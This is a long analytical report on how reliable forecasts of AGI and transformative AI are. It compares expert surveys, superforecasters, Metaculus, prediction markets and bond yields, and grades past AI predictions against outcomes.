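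One argument against relying on AI experts' forecasts is that nobody gets enough feedback on 30-year forecasts to become good at them, whereas researchers find out within days or weeks whether an experiment worked. The date of AGI also depends on investment, energy, regulation and costs, which machine-learning researchers don't usually study. And the experts' answer changes by 69 years when the question asks about "occupations" instead of "tasks", which wouldn't happen if they knew the date precisely.

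The institute compared the forecasts of LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in 408 pairings and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%, when about 20 would be expected by chance. So people who build AI don't seem to forecast very differently from people who study its effects, possibly because everyone relies on the same public evidence. But the groups had around 70 to 120 people each, so the comparison could easily miss modest differences.

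Disagreement within the panel is much larger. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The median doesn't show this spread, and because the spread is so wide, a small survey could get a very different result depending on which experts replied.

Working closely with AI may make people less sure of their forecasts. Tech Brew (2025) reported that another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, found more uncertainty among those closest to the technology. If those people are right to be uncertain, a forecaster should use a wider range of dates, but their uncertainty doesn't show whether the median should be earlier or later.

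Grace argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She doesn't claim that the survey forecasts are highly reliable. Her argument is a good reason to pay attention to surveys, but it gives much less support for preferring 2047 to 2040 or 2060.

LEAP may eventually show which experts deserve more weight. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it wants to find the panelists who were most accurate on questions such as progress on a coding benchmark, and see what they believe about other topics. If those panelists expect AGI much sooner than the rest, that would be a reason to make the panel's date earlier, although people who predict next year's benchmark scores well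 may not be good at predicting AGI.

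## Do superforecasters and prediction markets add independent evidence?

Most people who answer expert surveys know about AI but have no track record as forecasters. Superforecasters have a track record, mainly on short-term political and economic questions, and traders in a market lose money when they are wrong. If these groups arrived at dates similar to the experts', the dates would be more credible, but the agreement would add little if the groups had mostly based their forecasts on what the experts said.

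### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months in 2022. During the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and explained their reasoning in writing, with prizes for good explanations (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts, so for distant questions they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other good forecasters will say. This works if everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, but it also rewards anyone who correctly guesses a shared mistake.

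One question was when "advanced AI" would arrive, meaning a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Another was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists.

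| Median forecast, October 2022 | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI (90% range) | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 85% |

About 30 superforecasters answered each question, but only nine AI specialists gave a date for advanced AI, and five answered the question about Bostrom. The forecasts closed in 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so they don't show what forecasters think now. In the spring of 2026, the superforecasters on the Institute's standing panel gave a median of 2047 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, but they used a different test for AGI.

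As in the AI Impacts surveys, the wording mattered a lot. A straight line between the superforecasters' answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much. Bostrom might affirm AGI well before such AI exists, but different definitions can't explain all the inconsistencies. In the same survey, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only 3% by 2100. Some of them must have given the longer period a lower probability.

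The Institute also put some of the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's biological anchors model, keeping her estimate of how much compute transformative AI requires. This gave about a 3% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2030 and a 20% chance by 2050, compared with Cotra's 8% and 46%, and moved the median to about 2080. Hadshar cautions that these results aren't the superforecasters' own views on transformative AI. The results do show that the superforecasters expected compute to grow even more slowly than Cotra did. One team thought spending on training would soon exceed the budgets of the largest companies. Effective compute has since grown much faster than the superforecasters or Cotra expected, so the 2080 date deserves little weight.

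Participants who expected AI early pointed to impressive language models, the possibility that scaling alone would be enough, and progress that had already outpaced earlier predictions. Some thought an arms race or quantum computing could speed things up further. Those who expected it late thought that AGI would need new breakthroughs, that most human behaviour isn't digitised and so can't serve as training data, and that AI researchers have often been too optimistic. They also thought regulation, war or other catastrophes could delay it. One team raised the practical problem that a company with a very capable system might not bother to teach it to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

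### The tests on Metaculus

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can answer a question about a date by drawing a probability curve over the years. Metaculus keeps each person's latest curve, gives recent ones more weight, and averages them into a *community prediction*. Headlines usually report its median. The site's published formula has given the nth-oldest forecast a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,800 forecasters, the newest 57 or so carry half the weight, so the median can move just because different people submitted forecasts that month.

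Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. In each, one unified system has to pass all four tests:

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal for chatbots | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% in every subject of the MMLU exam, and 90% on average |
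| Problem solving | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten such exams | 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 |

An AI could pass every test in the left-hand column without any visible effect on the economy. The tests in the right-hand column are harder, but the two written ones resemble benchmarks that are now largely too easy for AI companies' models. A robot that builds one model car in a laboratory may still be too slow and expensive for a factory. To pass a long Turing test, an AI has to hide how fast it is and how much it knows, and few customers would pay for that ability.

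AI could also become transformative before it passes the tests. An AI that did all the world's research and office work would be transformative even if it couldn't assemble the Ferrari.

The medians have moved a long way:

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | About 50 years away |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| December 2024 | October 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
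| September 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |

The first figure comes from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and the 2022 figures come from Hadshar. The later figures are community predictions on two Metaculus questions, both from 2020. The prediction for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had moved six months later by September 2025. The prediction for *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 2033 in February 2026 and September 2032 in March.

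The median forecast on the general AI question moved about 30 years earlier between 2020 and 2022, then another ten years earlier by early 2025, when it was 2030 or 2031. Over the next year it moved two or three years later, even though time horizons were growing faster than before. Forecasters may have become more doubtful about robots, or a more cautious group may have been forecasting. We can't tell which from the median alone.

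According to 80,000 Hours, in February 2026 the community gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. A straight line between the two gives roughly 40% by the end of 2031. That is much higher than a base rate supports. However, it is the probability that an AI passes four tests, and the probability of a transformed economy could be higher or lower.

### Betting on AGI

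Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events, has a market on when OpenAI will achieve AGI. An April 2026 copy of the market in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. If we treat these prices as probabilities, they imply about a 13% chance in each year from 2027 through 2029, provided it hasn't happened before that year. If that rate continued, the probability would reach 58% by the end of 2031.

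But the market pays out if OpenAI *announces* that it has attained AGI. A company might announce this early for the publicity, or avoid the term because it attracts regulators. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, another real-money exchange, put the chance of such an announcement in the following year at 11% to 15%, while traders on Manifold, which uses play money, thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036.

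Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and in April 2026 showed an expected year of 2036, about four years later than the Metaculus median. Manifold's figure is a mean, and a long tail of late dates makes a mean later than a median, so the two forecasts may differ by less than that. The Manifold market also had only 23 traders.

Even a busy market would have trouble with a distant event, because a bet ties up money for years. Take a contract that pays $100 in 24 years if there is still no AGI. If safe investments earn 4% a year, someone who is certain of winning should pay at most

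100/1.04²⁴ ≈ $39

The opposite bet can therefore cost up to $61 before even a completely confident sceptic has a reason to bet against it. Kalshi's market had about three and a half years left in April, and over that time the same effect could hold the price up only to about 13%, so it can't account for most of the 44%. An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on staked money.

Traders may also value their winnings differently in different futures. Money is useless to someone whom AI has killed, and worth less to someone whom AI has made very rich. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance but expects a dollar to be worth half as much to them if it arrives. At a price q, the bet breaks even when

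0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5 × q

which gives q ≈ 33%. The price would then understate what the trader believes by 17 percentage points.

Someone also has to judge whether the forecast event happened. The Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required "industry experts" to agree that it had. One commenter wanted to bet but rejected that condition, arguing that such experts are biased. Alexander complains that the details of resolution criteria keep surprising people on both prediction markets and Metaculus.

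### What interest rates might reveal

Bond markets don't need anyone to decide what counts as AGI, and people trade far more money in them than in prediction markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that investors who expected transformative AI would push up long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

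In the simplest model, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, δ the yearly risk of extinction, g the growth of consumption, and γ how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ = 1%, no extinction risk, γ = 1 and 2% growth, the rate is 3%. With 30% growth, which Chow and colleagues use as their threshold for transformative AI that goes well, it is 31%.

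Investors who are unsure would push rates up much less. Suppose they assign a probability p to being dead or extremely rich when a 30-year bond pays out, either of which would make the bond practically worthless to them. The bond then loses a share p of its value, and its yearly yield rises by about −ln(1 − p)/30. That is 2.3 percentage points for p = 50%, 0.35 for 10%, and 0.1 for 3%. If investors shared a 50% forecast, it should be visible in the bond market, but nobody could tell 3% from 10% among the other things that move interest rates.

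To show that growth affects rates in practice, Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They also used forecasters' inflation expectations for 89 countries. Higher real rates tended to come before higher growth. They concede that the comparison across the four countries is only a correlation and that its data points overlap. None of those countries has ever grown at close to 30% a year, so the argument extends the pattern far beyond the data.

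In the original post, Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Someone who believes the second can bet against long-term bonds and would profit as soon as other investors came to agree, without waiting for transformative AI to arrive.

Economists have raised several objections. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that people's incentive to save depends on the kind of economic growth they expect. If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar will matter less in the future, but if it brings a treatment that adds 50 healthy years, people might save hard to afford it. Someone who fears extinction may also keep saving in case humanity survives.

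Other models disagree even about whether transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates. In Maresca (2025), households compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives, which pushes interest rates up early. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

The most direct test so far also found that rates fell. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US government bond yields around major AI releases. The first version covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and the July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases that moved the median Metaculus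 forecast for general AI to an earlier date.

In their simple model, such a decline means that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of extinction or extreme abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 years the second figure adds up to roughly three percentage points. It would be odd if faster AI progress made investors expect less transformation. Andrews and Farboodi don't insist on this reading, and the decline might have another cause, such as AI's gains going to wealthy people who save most of them. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest instead that AI-driven growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

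Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download, according to Andrews and Farboodi. Investors seem to react to AI news, but economists would have to agree on whether expecting transformative AI raises or lowers interest rates before anyone could use those rates to estimate when it will arrive.

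### Who has been reading whom?

The sources cited by the tournament teams included Cotra's report and her 2022 update, the AI Impacts survey, the falling Metaculus medians, and Karnofsky's summary of the evidence, which included Cotra's anchors and Davidson's base rates. When Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, the change could reach the tournament both directly and through Metaculus forecasters who had read her. Someone who then counted Cotra, Metaculus and the tournament as three independent sources would count part of her update three times.

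The forecasters also influenced one another. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' predicted dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI specialists grew by 35%. Agreement after a long discussion may mean that the best arguments persuaded people, but the forecasts of 30 people who have talked for months aren't independent.

The markets also draw on Metaculus. Manifold copied one Metaculus question outright, and the description of its market on weak AGI quotes the Metaculus median. Even the bond study relies on Metaculus to identify which releases were good news about AI progress.

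People who read the same material can still reach different conclusions. In October 2022, superforecasters predicted advanced AI in 2060, while Metaculus predicted 2040 on a somewhat harder question about general AI. The superforecasters gave more weight to the long history of failed predictions and less to the latest models. Their forecast is useful as a second opinion on shared evidence, but Todd found that superforecasters underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did, which counts against that opinion.

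Bond investors are probably the most independent group, because most of them set prices for reasons that have nothing to do with AI forecasts. For the same reason, their prices provide little evidence about any particular year. A Metaculus median near 2032 justifies only a slight adjustment to a forecast that already accounts for Cotra's model and the expert surveys. It is much weaker evidence than one might expect from 1,800 forecasters.

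## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI yet. But people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of their dates have passed. Forecasters have also recently made many predictions about benchmarks, revenue and other things that can be checked within a few years.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 computers would pass his test about 30% of the time. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, for instance by taking the middle of a range.

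The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 34% of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 39% of the other 33. It was also the most common range among the 15 predictions that had already failed. One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes someone's work sound important but won't embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

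Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how people arrived at their predictions, and had read "expert authority" as "expert". As a result, Kurzweil and Moravec appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title, and noted that Grace could find it because the data were public.

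Armstrong then compared the groups properly, though with little data:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People working on AGI were the most likely to expect it soon. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who think AGI is near are more likely to enter the field, so experts' dates are probably too early, perhaps by decades. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the database, the median prediction since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. If human-level AI arrives before 2042, as many forecasters now expect, the AGI researchers will have been closer. Optimists are probably drawn to the field, but AGI researchers may also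 have known something that others didn't.

Moravec's first date for human-level AI, 2010, was wrong. His second, 2040, is still open, and if the shorter forecasts of late 2026 are right, he overcorrected. Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, three years from now. His date looks much better now than it did in 2012, when half of the AI researchers' predictions in the database were for after 2050. But Moravec reached both of his dates by similar reasoning, so one good date wouldn't show that the reasoning works. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a later paper by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, included Kurzweil's predictions as a case study. It found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement.

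### Scored forecasts from before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities participants gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three are about language models' scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is about AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

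| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view over the superforecasters'. But all four depended mainly on how fast language models improved, and counting them as one result with an average ratio gives odds of only about 3 to 1.

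The superforecasters' weakness seems to have been specific to AI, because they and the experts were almost equally accurate on short-range questions overall. Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they don't underestimate new technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

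Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the medians beat this rule.

In an earlier, smaller experiment, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that here too, progress exceeded what both AI experts and superforecasters expected. The superforecasters, from the forecasting company Hypermind, were furthest off, while the Metaculus community and Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

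In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger test from Metaculus, a forecasting tournament with prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the value of technology companies.

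This is consistent with AI doing surprisingly well on tests while its wider effects lag behind. But Prieto doubts that some of the other questions measured AI progress. One set was about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others were about the number of papers published in six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast the field is growing. Most of the questions also closed before, or soon after, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

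Metaculus's forecasts about AI weren't very accurate. Metaculus scores a probability curve against a flat one, which treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely and scores zero. The community's average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions on all subjects, and about 30% of its forecasts did worse than the flat curve. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reports a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the forecasts contained some information, but not much.

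### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did better on benchmarks in 2025. The website AI Digest asked people around the start of that year to predict where AI would be at the end of it, and 421 answered. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
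| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

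Most of the median forecasts of benchmark scores were close, and the errors went in both directions. However, a forecast can be close to the actual score and still misjudge the size of the gain. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected a gain of 16 percentage points, and the actual gain was nine.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. This was partly because the survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure. The three companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple in a year when it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19 billion.

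Forecasters also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were in cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters.

Forecasts for 2026 were much further below the actual results. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd joined the expert panel LEAP and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most of the panel. According to Todd, AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year earlier.

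Respondents to AI Digest's survey had predicted FrontierMath's score for the end of 2025 almost exactly, so it was possible to foresee the faster progress. In early 2025, Todd wasn't sure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points. When a score grows exponentially, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark with very low scores can be only a few doublings from being solved.

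The LEAP panel made a similar mistake with METR's time horizons in the spring of 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success took people 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

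Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That was METR's original pace, and it is about half as fast as its newer one. Doubling every 3.6 months would have taken the horizon to about 7.5 hours by the end of the year. Todd had predicted six hours, which looks good against METR's November result, equivalent to about 5.4 hours at 80% success, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

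The largest error was in mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem about 28 years before the AI researchers' median date of 2054. Todd says AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026. He had put the chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

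Armstrong and Sotala had warned about this difficulty in 2012. They thought people could predict "grind", meaning progress that takes mainly money and hard work, much better than insight. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since the nineteenth century. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. This supports their point, but it also suggests that AI can turn some problems of insight into problems of grind.

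### How well has *AI 2027* held up?

The *AI 2027* scenario is unusually easy to check because it gives figures for particular months. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario, estimates that overall progress during 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace. At a pace of 50%, something the scenario expected after six months would take a year.

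Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June, and OpenAI was worth that much in October 2025. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, and computing power grew mostly on schedule.

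The overall figure depends on how the results are combined. The authors averaged the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then averaged the categories. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 75%, mainly because seven of them were about computing power. The time-horizon result also depends on what counts as the prediction. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of their model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but only 66% as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error.

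By August 2026 the forecasters' estimate had risen to 70–90%, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They thought their biggest numerical error was overestimating public attention, since a survey showed no growth in the share of people who named AI an important issue. They also wrongly expected that by mid-2026 China would have merged its AI companies' efforts into a national project, and that the leading American company would be secure against criminal gangs and its own disgruntled staff.

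AI's speed-up of AI research was also well behind schedule, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large it had been in early 2025. Three months later, METR's findings at Anthropic put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Little of that change can be real progress in so short a time, so the August grade, METR's figure or both must be substantially wrong.

Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace could still be faster than the authors themselves forecast, since their medians were later than the scenario. They calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace, well before Lifland's original median of 2030 for the slightly harder superhuman coder.

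Revenue has since moved far ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual figure was around $65 billion.

### Predictions that came too early

Heads of AI companies are the main group that Todd found too optimistic, though only slightly. What they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18. That error is small in absolute terms, but 18 months is three times as long as predicted, which is enough to disrupt plans made for the earlier date.

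Nathan Benaich and his colleagues have published yearly predictions about AI since 2018. By their own count in the State of AI Report (2026), 33 of 69 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. They did worst on investment, geopolitics and hardware. In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend more than a billion dollars training a single model within a year, but it took longer. They think most of their errors were about timing rather than direction. Their 48% success rate would be excellent for events with a 10% chance but poor for events with a 90% chance. They didn't attach probabilities to the predictions, so the rate can't show whether they were overconfident.

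Another widely read forecast was the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of its major predictions as of mid-2026. Three were on track, four were still open or too early to judge, and one was clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that AI models anyone can download would become less important.

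AI's economic effects have also lagged behind its capabilities. AI has solved famous mathematical problems but has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. Most forecasters expected this lag, including Todd, who wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. Adoption has been somewhat faster than forecast. Most of the LEAP panel expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

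Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue growth doesn't fit the claim about usefulness very well, since customers have paid much more for AI than even the enthusiasts who answered AI Digest's survey expected. Public concern fits it better, since both those enthusiasts and the AI Futures Project expected concern to grow much more than it did.

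### Direction and calibration

A forecaster who consistently errs in one direction can still be well calibrated if the stated ranges are wide enough, while one who is right on average can be badly overconfident.

For each question in the Metaculus tournament, Prieto looked up where the true value fell on the forecasters' probability curve. If the curves are well calibrated, a tenth of the results fall in each tenth of the curve. He found no sign of bias across all the questions combined, because forecasters had been too cautious about benchmarks and too bold about computing power and papers, and these errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For example, if one result falls at the 95th percentile and another at the 5th, their average is the 50th, which looks perfect, but both results lie outside the range where the forecaster expected 80% of results to fall.

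He also found that when forecasters expected too much progress, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of their curve than between the 10th and the 50th. With good calibration, it would fall in the second range four times as often as in the first, so the curves were much too narrow on those questions.

Forecasts sometimes reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the outcome. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, asked his readers to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 with ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini (2025) plotted the ranges for a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest. They were so narrow and scattered that no possible result fell inside more than half of them. At least half of these people will therefore be wrong, though each claimed only a 10% chance of being wrong. He reports the same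 overconfidence on all 30 questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who expected AI to fizzle out. His readers aren't a random sample, but they probably follow AI more closely than most people.

The errors on benchmarks are harder to interpret because they aren't independent. Twenty errors with the same cause are only slightly stronger evidence of poor forecasting than one. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave a 10% chance that language models would improve very quickly. If they did, the forecaster would have underestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, even if 10% was a reasonable estimate.

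The same applies to the researchers' forecast for mathematics. Someone with a median of 2054 who assumed the same chance every year would have given AI almost a 5% chance of solving a famous problem by the end of 2026. One event with a 5% chance doesn't prove much on its own, even if it happens 28 years before the median. This one counts for more because forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks in Steinhardt's experiment, the 2022 tournament and LEAP. After the first of these surprises, a well-calibrated group should have moved its forecasts or widened its ranges enough to avoid repeating the error so often.

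### Which forecasts get graded

The record of AI forecasts can mislead because the errors it shows depend on whether the predicted event has happened. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so predictions of it can so far be shown to be too early but not too late. AI has already solved a famous mathematical problem, so researchers who expected that after 2026 were too late, and a prediction was too early only if its date passed before the problem was solved. Someone who looks only at human-level AI will conclude that forecasters are too optimistic, while someone who looks only at the mathematical problem will conclude that they are too pessimistic.

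Questions about a value on a fixed date avoid this problem, because they resolve on that date whether progress is fast or slow. Most of the benchmark and revenue questions were of this kind, so they are fairer evidence. But they cover only things that are easy to measure, and Epoch AI notes that some people at AI companies are employed to raise SWE-bench scores. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasts about how well AI can manage a project or give useful advice, so forecasters may have been less wrong about AI in general than about benchmarks.

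The choice of forecasters matters too. Half of the people who answered AI Digest's survey expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Their good record on benchmarks in 2025 says little about the accuracy of a typical economist or AI researcher. (Within the survey, people who expected such machines later than 2030 did about equally well.)

People also remember forecasters who turned out to be right. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted AI's success in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but if 200 commentators each make a bold prediction with a 2% chance of coming true, about four will be right by luck. To judge whether Schmidt was skilful, we would need to see his other predictions.

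People who expected AI soon were more likely to end up in the record of older forecasts. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that someone who expects AI within ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. Databases can make this worse. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The original version of Armstrong and Sotala's database included Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's. AI Impacts estimates that public statements give dates up to about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people.

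The evidence for the common belief that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic is mixed. The cleaned-up database has only six predictions from before 1980, and all six people expected AI sooner than the typical 30 years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* cites a larger survey that the AI researcher Donald Michie ran in the 1970s. It had about ten times as many respondents, and most of them thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

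## What would a calibrated forecaster need to show?

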